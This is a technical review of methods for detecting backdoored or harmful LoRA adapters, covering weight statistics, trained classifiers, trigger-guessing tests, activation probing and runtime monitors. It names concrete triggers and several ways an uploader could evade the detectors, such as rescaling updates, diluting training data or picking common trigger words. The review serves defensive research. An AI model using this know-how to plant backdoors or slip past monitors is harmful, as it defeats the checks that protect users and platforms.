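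The most promising way to use a language adapter's weights is therefore to compare them with those of adapters whose training data is known. A platform that has removed an adapter trained on a particular dataset could train a few reference adapters on the same data and check new uploads against them. Rane's perfect matches suggest that this could work, but they come from one small model, a nearly identical training procedure and a closed list of 18 datasets. An adapter trained on a dataset outside the list would still receive the label of the closest known dataset, unless the platform also set a minimum similarity for a match.

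## Can the weights alone reveal a backdoor?

Researchers have built detectors that separate backdoored language-model adapters from harmless ones almost perfectly without running any model. The best results come from tests in which the new adapters closely resemble the ones used to fit the detector. Accuracy often falls when the trigger, the base model or the training method changes. The tests also include too few harmless adapters to estimate how many a detector would wrongly flag on a public hub.

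### Why a backdoor might concentrate an update

A backdoor links one trigger to one response. An update that does only this can have the form described in the previous section, ΔW = γwaᵀ, where the cue a now matches the trigger and w pushes the output towards the response. The varied questions and answers in ordinary training data push the weights in many different directions. The poisoned examples all push the same way, so their part of the update could become much stronger than the other parts. The SVD of ΔW would then have one large singular value, with the rest much smaller.

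However, harmless adapters can also have concentrated updates, because their tasks can be narrow too, such as answering every film review with "positive" or "negative". Singular values can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor concentrates the update more than ordinary tasks do. The image-generator experiment does not establish whether this happens. Its classifier partly identified subjects hidden behind a trigger from u₁, but it had already learned from examples of the same subjects.

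### PEFTGuard and the PADBench collection

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on labelled adapters to tell harmless ones from backdoored ones, without assuming what mark a backdoor leaves. They built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters that covers several base models, datasets, triggers and variants of LoRA. Most settings have 250 harmless and 250 backdoored adapters, with 80% used for training and 20% for testing. Poisoned examples made up 5% of each backdoored adapter's training data.

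The network takes complete updates as input. Each attention layer of a language model has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers multiply out the updates to the query and value matrices in all 32 layers, which gives 64 matrices with more than a billion entries in total. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, condenses these entries before the rest of the network classifies the adapter.

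PEFTGuard correctly classified 98.3% to 100% of the test adapters for Llama-2-7B in each of eleven combinations of dataset and trigger. The triggers included rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. Separate classifiers for six other base models were about as accurate. On a set of instruction-following adapters where PEFTGuard scored 100%, MNTD, an older detector that runs the model on specially chosen queries, scored 51%. PEFTGuard still reached 97% with only 100 training adapters.

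The paper also claims that the detector transfers to ranks, LoRA variants and attacks that were not in its training data. The evidence is strongest for ranks. A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 98.7% accurate at all other ranks tested from 8 to 1,024, and 96% accurate at rank 2,048. A classifier trained on standard LoRA was at least 99% accurate on the variants QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA.

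It failed on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Accuracy was 50% and the AUROC was 0.000, so every backdoored adapter scored below every harmless one. Reversing the score would have given perfect results, but a reviewer without labelled AdaLoRA adapters couldn't have known to do that.

The claim about new attacks needs the most qualification. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on adapters with one kind of trigger and tested on adapters with another. The adapters sort news stories by topic. In the last column, the training data included the three attacks not used in the test.

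| Trigger in the test adapters | Trained on inserted sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 93% |
| Rare word | 54.3% | 100% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 90% |
| Sentence structure | 54.3% | 50.0% | 99.3% | 50.0% | 91% |
| Biblical style | 64.3% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 95% |

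With one exception, a classifier trained on one attack did little better than guessing on the others. Part of the problem was the threshold. The classifier trained on inserted sentences had an AUROC of 0.965 on biblical style, so it mostly ranked the adapters correctly, even though its labels were only 64.3% accurate. A platform could choose a better threshold by checking scores on adapters it knows to be harmless. This would help less where the ranking was poor, as with the classifier trained on rare words, whose AUROC on the other attacks was between 0.66 and 0.72.

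To get the results in the last column, Sun and colleagues used extra data, a training method that groups adapters of the same class together, and an average of the weights of three trained networks. Accuracy on the sentence-structure attack fell from 91% to 68% without the averaging, and to 74% without the grouping method. Even the full method misclassified between 5% and 10% of adapters, on attacks that resemble the others because all four alter the input text.

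PEFTGuard also needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of the weight updates change. A platform would have to train a hundred or more reference adapters for each base model with different dimensions, including models released later.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is much smaller and relies on the concentration hypothesis. It computes five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices in a single layer, the 21st. Logistic regression combines these 20 numbers into one score. The table describes the statistics and gives each one's AUROC for separating backdoored from harmless adapters when used alone, averaged over the four matrices.

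| Statistic | What it measures | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value, σ₁ | Strength of the strongest part | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | Overall size of the update | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Share of σ₁ | σ₁ divided by the sum of all singular values | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | How evenly strength is spread over the parts | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
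| Kurtosis | Whether a few entries are far larger than the rest | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

To compute the entropy, the detector divides each singular value by their sum to get shares π₁, π₂ and so on, then calculates

H = −(π₁ log π₁ + π₂ log π₂ + … + πᵣ log πᵣ)

Suppose one rank-4 update has strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four strengths of 2.5. The strongest part has a share of 0.7 in the first update and 0.25 in the second. The entropy is 0.94 in the first and 1.39 in the second, which is the maximum for four parts. The concentration hypothesis therefore predicts a high share and a low entropy for backdoored adapters. Four of the five statistics come from the small matrix that the QR method produces, but the kurtosis requires multiplying out the whole update.

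For each base model, the researchers trained 400 harmless adapters for calibration, 50 on each of eight datasets that included general instructions, mathematics, code and film reviews. They also trained 100 backdoored adapters, half with the trigger "cf" and half with "Important update:". They fitted the classifier on four-fifths of this calibration set and used the rest to choose the threshold. The final test used 50 new harmless and 50 new backdoored adapters per model, and the detector classified all 300 correctly across the three models. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, an earlier version of the work, tested only Llama-3.2-3B and reported 97% accuracy with a false-positive rate below 2%.

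The table only partly supports the hypothesis. The two measures of concentration, share and entropy, separated the groups better than the two measures of size. But the best single statistic for Llama was kurtosis, which does not measure how strength is divided among the parts. The researchers also counted a statistic as informative whether backdoored adapters scored higher or lower on it, because the direction sometimes differed between models. The averages therefore show that the groups differ, but not that backdoored updates are always more concentrated.

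A separate test on Llama gives more direct evidence that the strongest part of the update can contain the attacker's response. The researchers took the leading direction of the update to the output matrix and listed the 20 vocabulary entries it most favoured. They recorded the position of the first entry related to "HACKED", the response they had planted, or 21 if there was none. The average was 21.0 for harmless adapters, 20.35 when 1% of the training data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. A reviewer might therefore be able to read a strongly trained response from the weights, but the response almost never appeared for the weakest backdoors. The test also needs the base model's vocabulary matrix, so a reviewer who has only the adapter file cannot run it.

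The perfect score may not carry over to a hub. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, so the test did not measure how well the detector handles a new trigger. PEFTGuard's results suggest that a new trigger could make a large difference, although its classifier processes the weights differently.

The choice of clean data may also have made the task easier. The paper lists the datasets behind the harmless adapters, but not those behind the clean examples for the backdoored adapters. If these examples came from only one or two datasets, the classifier could have learned to recognise those datasets instead of the backdoor. In Rane's experiment, 48 numbers were enough to match every adapter to its dataset, so this is a realistic concern. PADBench controls for this better, since Sun and colleagues used the same source data for the harmless and backdoored adapters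 in the news and film-review tasks.

The description of the experiments also suggests that the researchers' adapters modified only the layer that the detector reads. An adapter that modifies every layer can spread a backdoor across them, which may leave less of it in any single layer. The choice of layer mattered in the researchers' tests, where layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several measures of separation. The researchers also assume that the uploader does not know about the detector or try to evade it.

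### A size statistic that fails on a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, preprint, May 2026) studies adapters that modify more of the model. These adapters turn a language model into a security filter that labels text as benign or as a prompt injection, an attempt to slip unauthorised instructions into an AI system. With a backdoored adapter, the filter labels an injection as benign if a citation of a particular internet standard (an RFC) comes before it.

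The main experiment used Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 34 rank-16 adapters, of which 30 were backdoored and four were harmless. The backdoors' average success rate ranged from about 31% to 94%, depending on the amount of poisoned data. Each adapter file contains 196 updates, one for each of seven matrices in each of 28 layers. Four of the seven are attention matrices, and the other three are in the feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately.

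Lelle computed 19 statistics from these updates. The most successful one starts with the size of each update, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix:

s = ‖ΔW‖ / √(nm)

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm of ΔW, which has n rows and m columns. The statistic is the standard deviation of s over all 196 updates, so it measures how unevenly the adapter changes the model. It separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

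However, the margin was only about 1%. The highest value among the harmless adapters was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and the lowest among the backdoored ones was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. This gap is about a third as wide as the range covered by the four harmless adapters. Lelle describes it as roughly ten times that range, which does not match the reported values. Lelle also used the same 34 adapters to choose the threshold and to measure its accuracy.

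In Lelle's experiment, the average entropy of the MLP updates was lower in backdoored adapters, as the concentration hypothesis predicts, and had an AUROC of 0.917. Lelle's conclusion that the results decisively reject the hypothesis is therefore too strong. It is based on several other measures of concentration, which scored only between 0.52 and 0.64. Size was the better guide in this experiment, whereas concentration was better in the one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The two studies differ in the task, the planted response and the matrices they examined, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

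Lelle also trained three adapters with so little poisoned data that the trigger had no effect beyond ordinary classification errors. All three still scored higher on the size statistic than any of the four harmless adapters. Similarly, in PADBench, the AdaLoRA adapters with a planted backdoor gave the attacker's response to only 11% of triggered inputs, yet a classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters identified them perfectly. Both detectors may be responding to traces of the poisoned examples, whether or not a working backdoor resulted.

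A platform might welcome this, since even a failed backdoor attempt is a reason to distrust an uploader. But the poisoned examples in Lelle's experiment were injections labelled as benign, and an honest dataset with labelling mistakes contains examples of the same kind. Lelle did not train a comparison group on ordinary mislabelled data, so the experiment cannot show whether the statistic would also flag careless uploaders.

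The same method gave very different results on other base models. The table shows the AUROC of the winning statistic and of a simpler one, the average of s over all updates.

| Base model and rank | Harmless / backdoored adapters | Standard deviation of s | Average of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 / 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 / 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 / 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
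| Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | 3 / 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 | 4 / 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |

On the 7B model, none of the 19 statistics had an AUROC above 0.70. The best one detected nine of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the harmless ones. Weak backdoors do not explain the failure, because in one group of three adapters the trigger worked 96% of the time, yet the average standard deviation was 6.13 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for the harmless adapters.

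Lelle traces the failure to the random seed, which determines the starting values in A, the order of the training examples and, in this study, which examples are poisoned. Among 7B adapters with the same seed, the statistic varied by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ across all amounts of poisoned data. Changing the seed shifted it by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a fixed amount of poisoned data. Poisoning had raised the statistic by about four standard deviations of the harmless adapters' values on the 1.5B model, but by about a quarter of a standard deviation on the 7B model. A reviewer does not know the uploader's seed and cannot correct for it.

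PEFTGuard's near-perfect results on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B show that the weights of larger models can still contain a usable signal. Its classifier was trained on hundreds of labelled adapters and used every entry of the updates it read, while Lelle's statistics reduce each adapter to a single number. This suggests that summary statistics can fail at this size, and that a platform would need a more resource-intensive classifier.

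The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. In the rank experiments, backdoored adapters scored higher than harmless ones at each rank, but the scores of both groups shifted with rank. The threshold chosen at rank 16 missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all six adapters at rank 32, including the harmless ones. The configuration file gives the rank, so a platform could set a separate threshold for each. A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the groups are this small. A statistic with no connection to backdoors would rank three backdoored adapters above three harmless ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tested 19 statistics. The same caution applies to the Llama result, where the average of s had a perfect score but the statistic that had performed best on Qwen was close to chance.

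### Which parts of the model carry the backdoor

On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the average size of the MLP updates was 1.9% to 2.9% larger in backdoored adapters, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for the attention updates. Lelle tested whether the MLP produced the hidden behaviour by running one backdoored adapter on 30 inputs containing the trigger and replacing some of its internal values with those from a harmless adapter. If the attack stops when a component receives the harmless values, the backdoor depends on that component.

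With no outputs replaced, the attack worked on 73% of inputs. Replacing the output of the MLP's final matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3%. Replacing the output of the gate, another MLP matrix, reduced it to 10% at best. Replacing the output of the attention value matrix reduced it to 47% at best, and Lelle did not test the other three attention matrices. The gate matrix had grown the most in the backdoored adapters, but the final matrix had a larger effect on behaviour, so the size of a change is an unreliable guide to its importance.

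This comparison used only one pair of adapters, but it suggests a gap in the other two detectors. PEFTGuard and the 20-number method read only attention matrices, which was reasonable for their test adapters because those modified only attention. If an adapter also modifies the MLP, much of the backdoor may be in matrices that neither detector reads.

### Testing with guessed triggers

Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapter on its base model. It places each of 21 phrases before a set of known injections and records how often the filter calls them benign. It then computes the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap means one phrase has an unusual effect, and a high average means many phrases do.

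Both numbers separated the backdoored adapters from the harmless ones perfectly across all 34, even when the list lacked the exact trigger, as long as it contained citations of other RFCs. These citations were enough because the backdoor had generalised. At a level of poisoning where the trigger always activated it, citations of other RFCs with section numbers activated it 92% of the time, and similar citations of other standards did so 20% of the time. When Lelle removed every RFC from the list, the AUROC fell to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the average. At thresholds that flagged no harmless adapter, the detector then caught 25 or 26 of the 30 backdoored ones. On this model, the size statistic caught all those it missed.

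The thresholds also worked on other base models without adjustment. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the detector flagged all six backdoored adapters in the test, with gaps of 0.38 or more against a threshold of 0.025. It also flagged all three on Llama 3.2 1B. Each of these tests included only one harmless adapter, so they are better evidence that the detector finds backdoors on new models than that it avoids false alarms. In a later experiment on the original model, a harmless adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold.

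Success depends on guessing a phrase close enough to the trigger, and it is hard to predict which phrases are close enough. The Llama adapters, trained on the same poisoned data, had learned to respond mainly to "per", the first word of the citation, instead of to "RFC". The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated the two strongest backdoors 85% and 90% of the time, apparently because Llama splits "perfunctory" into fragments that begin with "per".

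The detector did much worse on a different trigger. Lelle trained three adapters to respond to a longer phrase, made up mostly of common English words, that claimed an administrator's authorisation. When the list contained no similar phrase, their gaps were between 0.019 and 0.031, while a harmless adapter scored 0.029. The average rate worked slightly better and clearly exceeded its threshold for two of the three. A platform that tested only with standards citations and generic claims of authority would probably have missed at least one working backdoor.

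The method also requires a task with a clearly wrong answer, so that a program can count errors. For example, a security filter makes an error when it calls an injection benign. For a general-purpose chat adapter, the reviewer would first have to decide what kind of response to look for. A reviewer who can run the adapter could also monitor the model's activations.

### What the error rates would mean on a hub

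Finding no false positives in a small test is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the probability that a detector flags none of n harmless adapters is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues flagged none of 50 harmless adapters for each base model, so the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 5.8% for each. The true rate could be far lower, but 50 adapters are too few to rule out a rate that would wrongly flag about 5,800 of every 100,000 harmless adapters. For Lelle's four harmless adapters, the bound would be 53%, and even that is too optimistic because the same four adapters determined the threshold.

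In the earlier example of a public hub, with one backdoor per thousand adapters and a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one flag in eleven was correct. In general, the share of correct flags depends on f, on the share of adapters that have a backdoor, p, and on the share of these that the detector catches, t:

share of correct flags = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 100,000 adapters, of which 100 have a backdoor. It assumes that the detector catches all 100 (t = 1).

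| False-positive rate | Harmless adapters flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5,794 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

Real detectors also miss some backdoors. PEFTGuard was 90% accurate on rare-word triggers after training on the other three attacks. If its error rate were the same for backdoored and harmless adapters, it would catch 90 of the 100 backdoored adapters and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would then be correct.

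Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1% would require testing it on about 300 harmless adapters without a single false positive. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000. The adapters would also have to be a random sample of the harmless ones people upload. In all three studies, the harmless adapters come from a few public datasets and similar training procedures, so even a larger test of the same kind could underestimate the false-positive rate on a hub.

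A detector with a 1% false-positive rate could still save a platform most of the work of testing. In the example above, it would flag 1,099 adapters, and the platform could run only those, instead of all 100,000, on their base models. But the platform would have to leave the unflagged adapters untested to save that work, so any backdoor the detector missed would reach users.

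## What does a reviewer learn by running the adapter on its base model?

An adapter file shows what the adapter adds to a model, but not when. In the simple form introduced above for image adapters, an update with cue a and output direction w changes the output for an input x by γ(aᵀx)w. A reviewer can estimate a and w from the file, but x is a list of numbers that the base model computes from the user's prompt. Without the base model, the reviewer cannot tell which prompts make aᵀx, and therefore the adapter's effect, large.

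With the base model at hand, the reviewer can run the same input with and without the adapter and compare the outputs. They can also compare the activations, the internal values that the model computes along the way, which reflect all the updates together. If updates in earlier layers have changed a matrix's input from x to x′, its output changes by

W′x′ − Wx = ΔWx′ + W(x′ − x)

The first term is the effect of the matrix's own update. The second is the effect of the earlier changes passing through the base weights W, which the adapter file does not contain.

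### The limits of testing outputs

A reviewer can start by comparing the base model's outputs with and without the adapter. This reveals the adapter's purpose when it shows up in ordinary use, but it is poor at detecting backdoors, because the reviewer has to use the trigger or, as in Lelle's test, something close to it.

Testing an adapter by generating outputs can also be illegal, as with the child sexual abuse material discussed earlier. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempting to generate such material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, regardless of the tester's intent or whether the attempt succeeds. The paper also cites the US clearinghouse for child exploitation reports, which received 67,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. An earlier auditing method avoids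 generating images, but it needs sample images of the content, which most reviewers cannot lawfully hold.

### Gaussian probing of image generators

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose to classify an image adapter by the activations it produces, without producing a picture. The image generators in their study start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. The researchers load the adapter onto its base model, draw m samples of random (Gaussian) noise, and let the model process each one for T = 30 steps without a text prompt. At every step t they record the activations H of a chosen layer. They then average over steps and samples:

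Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is the j-th noise sample. All adapters get the same samples, so differences in Φ come from the adapters. A linear classifier trained on labelled adapters predicts the category from Φ.

The argument for this method is that activations reflect each weight change according to how much it affects the model's computation. For a small update, the activations shift by approximately JΔ, where Δ lists the weight changes and J measures how sensitive the activations are to each one. Changes that hardly affect the computation therefore hardly affect Φ, whereas a classifier that takes the weights as input receives those changes at full size.

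Nobody decodes or views an image during this process, but removing noise for 30 steps leaves a nearly finished image in memory in compressed form, which the model's decoder could turn into a picture. The researchers present the method as legally viable, but a platform would need its own legal advice, particularly where the law covers attempts. The researchers avoided a related technique that adjusts the noise to make the classifier more accurate, because it might generate the material and could count as intent.

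In a controlled test, the researchers trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, with randomly chosen ranks, learning rates and dataset sizes. They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used a randomly compressed version of the weights. Both methods were almost perfect at telling the two kinds of adapter apart when the training and test adapters came from the same datasets. When they held out one dataset of each kind, the weight-based classifier did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and probing did better on SDXL.

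Suriyakumar and colleagues still consider probing more trustworthy. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, classifiers using activations could barely distinguish two datasets of the same kind, such as two collections of ordinary photographs, while classifiers using weights could distinguish datasets of either kind. They conclude that the weight classifier did better because it recognised datasets. This does not follow, because recognising familiar datasets would not have helped it with the held-out ones. The comparison shows that the weights contain information about the dataset, but not that the classifier relied on it to detect pornography.

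Their test on public adapters is better evidence. They collected more than 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, and labelled them as ordinary or pornographic from descriptions, sample images and user reports. The pornographic adapters had a median rank of 64, against 32 for the ordinary ones, and their median learning rate was twice as high. A classifier that used only the size of each layer's update did about as well as the one that used the compressed weights.

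An uploader can easily change an update's size. Scaling every layer's update in the test adapters to the same size lowered the weight classifier's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943. The scaling changes both the adapter's overall strength and the balance between layers, so the paper's description of it as preserving the adapter's behaviour is only roughly true.

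However, weight-based screening does not have to depend on the size of the update. Africa and colleagues used the leading directions u₁, which do not change when an update is scaled. Their age detector scored 0.992 both before and after they equalised the sizes of the updates.

### The test on real abuse adapters

Africa and colleagues could test their method only on lawful substitutes for abuse material. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested theirs on adapters made to produce abuse material, working through authorised organisations that kept custody of the files. They tested 18 such adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, along with ordinary and pornographic adapters from Civitai.

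Gaussian probing identified every abuse adapter on all three base models. The weight classifier did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87, probably because it had thousands of inputs and very few abuse adapters to learn from. Probing wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters as abuse adapters on the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% on FLUX.1-dev. It also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of the pornographic adapters this way. Some of those labels may be correct, since nobody knows whether the makers of those adapters trained them on abuse images.

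These are the most relevant results so far for a platform screening uploads, but the samples are small. A detector that catches only 85% of abuse adapters would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in 20, and one that catches 96% would catch all 74 FLUX adapters about as often. The paper also withholds where the abuse adapters came from, to avoid helping anyone find them, so outsiders cannot check whether the classifier responded to the content or to some other feature these adapters shared, such as an unusual training program or a modified base model.

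If the 37,779 adapters counted earlier for the makers of FLUX were all harmless, the 4.21% error rate on ordinary adapters would produce about 1,590 false and extremely serious accusations. A platform could therefore use the score to decide which adapters to refer for investigation, but not to remove uploads or report their makers automatically.

Probing can also cover the text encoder, which the u₁ method leaves out. In the controlled test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding text-encoder activations to those from the image network raised the detection rate for pornographic adapters by 28 percentage points. Image-network activations alone had missed adapters that modified only the text encoder.

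### Weights and activations compared on the same adapters

Africa and colleagues ran both methods on their own harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the AUROC for each method. For the combined result, they used 860 adapters and either joined the two sets of measurements or combined the two classifiers' predictions.

| What the classifier predicts | u₁ from the weights | Gaussian probing | Both |
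|---|---|---|---|
| Age group of the faces | 0.993 | 0.967 | not reported |
| Genus of the animals or plants | 0.987 | 0.860 | not reported |
| One of seven subject categories | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993 to 0.995 |

u₁ did better on four of the seven categories (age, genus, objects and land cover), and probing did better on the other three (birds, scenes and textures). The comparison probably understates what probing can do, because Africa and colleagues recorded activations only from the middle block of the image network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues combined several layers. The middle block may also be a poor choice, since when Africa and colleagues calculated u₁ for separate parts of the network, the middle block scored 0.783 and the layers before it scored 0.963.

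Combining the methods raises AUROC only slightly, but it substantially improves accuracy when the classifier has to name one category. On the 860 adapters, u₁ alone named the right category 74% of the time and probing alone did so 82% of the time, averaged over categories. Together they reached 88% to 90%. The combined AUROC was also higher than the 0.988 obtained by using the better method for each category, so the two methods must make some of their mistakes on different adapters within the same category.

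This suggests that a platform should send an adapter to a human reviewer when the two methods disagree, even if neither score is high. It also suggests that evading both methods would be harder for an uploader than evading either one alone, although nobody has tested this. All the adapters in the comparison were harmless, so the gain may differ for abuse material.

Probing an adapter takes far more computation than computing u₁, which needs only a little linear algebra on an ordinary processor. The probing in this comparison used 1,024 noise samples with 30 steps each, or 30,720 passes through the model per adapter. That is about as much computation as generating 1,024 images. At one second per image on a graphics processor, probing one adapter would take 17 minutes, and probing the 37,779 FLUX adapters would take about 10,700 hours.

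Fewer samples may be enough. Suriyakumar and colleagues used only four per adapter in the abuse test on FLUX.1-dev, which would reduce the total to about 42 hours on the same assumption. They still detected all 74 abuse adapters, but ordinary adapters produced more errors on this base model than on any other. A platform could reduce the time further by computing u₁ for every upload and probing only those with high or uncertain scores, but probing would then miss any harmful adapter with a clearly low u₁ score.

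### Finding the training topic from unrelated text

For language models, the most informative activations can come from text that has nothing to do with the adapter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of 10,000 samples of web text. At a layer halfway through the model, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result separately for each of the first five positions:

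δⱼ = average of (hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original))

Here hⱼ is the list of activations at position j. Effects that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out in the average, which leaves whatever the fine-tuning adds to every text.

The researchers interpret δ in two ways. With Patchscope, they insert δ into the model's computation on a simple prompt about repeating words and see which words the model predicts. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. With steering, they add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers an unrelated question, which pushes the answer towards the training topic.

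One of the test models had picked up a preference for cats from training data made up only of number sequences. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer was about cats and coffee. The most likely words from Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In this case, the activations revealed a preference that a reviewer could not have found by reading the training data.

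To measure how much this helps an audit, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, six played a game with a secret word, and one was the cat model. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. The agent generally had to identify the broad topic to get a 2 and specific details to get a 4.

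| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts of its own | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |

The last row is also the best evidence here that testing outputs can fail even when a model has no deliberate backdoor. Fifty prompts revealed the broad topic of fewer than half of these models, none of which had one. Activations were much better for finding the topic but usually didn't reveal the details. A reviewer might learn that an adapter concerns cake baking without learning which false claims about baking it teaches.

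The activation differences take little compute, since each model has to process only about 50,000 tokens. Steering and the agent's investigation take more work. The method does not need a collection of labelled adapters, which is an advantage over Gaussian probing and most weight-based classifiers.

### Why the traces appear and what removes them

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by favouring baking-related text in every context, and the training data contains no examples on other subjects to penalise this.

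They tested this explanation by removing the lean. At each position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse for all three models. On ordinary web text, it improved predictions for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the models had overfit. Gemma's predictions on web text became slightly worse, but replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the explanation.

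The explanation also implies that more varied training data should weaken the traces. The researchers held the number of fine-tuning documents at 40,000 and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web sample for every ten documents already reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of the two, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the traces.

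An uploader could therefore hide an adapter's topic by mixing public web text into the training data, though this sometimes weakens what the model learns. At the one-to-ten ratio, the smallest Llama model lost its traces of the topic but also learned the false facts less well. This drop was much smaller for Qwen and Gemma, so an uploader could often hide the topic and keep most of the intended effect.

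Backdoors should be even harder to find this way, although Minder and colleagues did not test them. Poisoned examples were only a few per cent of the training data in most of the earlier experiments, so an average over ordinary text would mainly reflect the other examples. That text would also almost never contain the trigger.

### Monitoring the model in use

If a reviewer cannot find the trigger in advance, an operator can still try to recognise it when someone uses it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weights to choose which directions to monitor in the activations during use. They subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and compute the SVD of the difference, which for an adapter is the update ΔW. They do this for the attention output matrix and the final MLP matrix in each layer, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.

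The monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each of these directions, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two align. It records the highest and lowest similarity for each direction on ordinary conversations. If any token in a later prompt has a similarity outside the range for that direction, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range to include the new value.

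This rule puts a limit on false alarms. Suppose ordinary prompts arrive in random order. The latest of n prompts has a chance of 1/n of setting a new highest value for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new lowest value. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions, so the limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 ordinary prompts. The actual rate can be lower, since an unusual prompt often falls outside several ranges at once.

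The table shows results for five backdoored LoRA models, for models backdoored by other training methods, and for models whose makers had tried to remove particular knowledge ("unlearning"). For the unlearned models, the monitor had to flag questions about that knowledge. False-positive rates are for ordinary conversations.

| Fine-tuned model | Prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False-positive rate |
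|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, inserted word or phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, several phrases, all required | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA, several phrases, any one sufficient | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA, context such as a stated year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA, particular topic | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93.1% to 100% | 93.3% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
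| Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned: harmful content | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 93% to 100% for backdoors, but that range excludes the LoRA model, whose rate was 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were so common in the ordinary conversations that the monitor had already included their effect in the normal range. They got a much better result with other trigger words, but an attacker can choose common ones.

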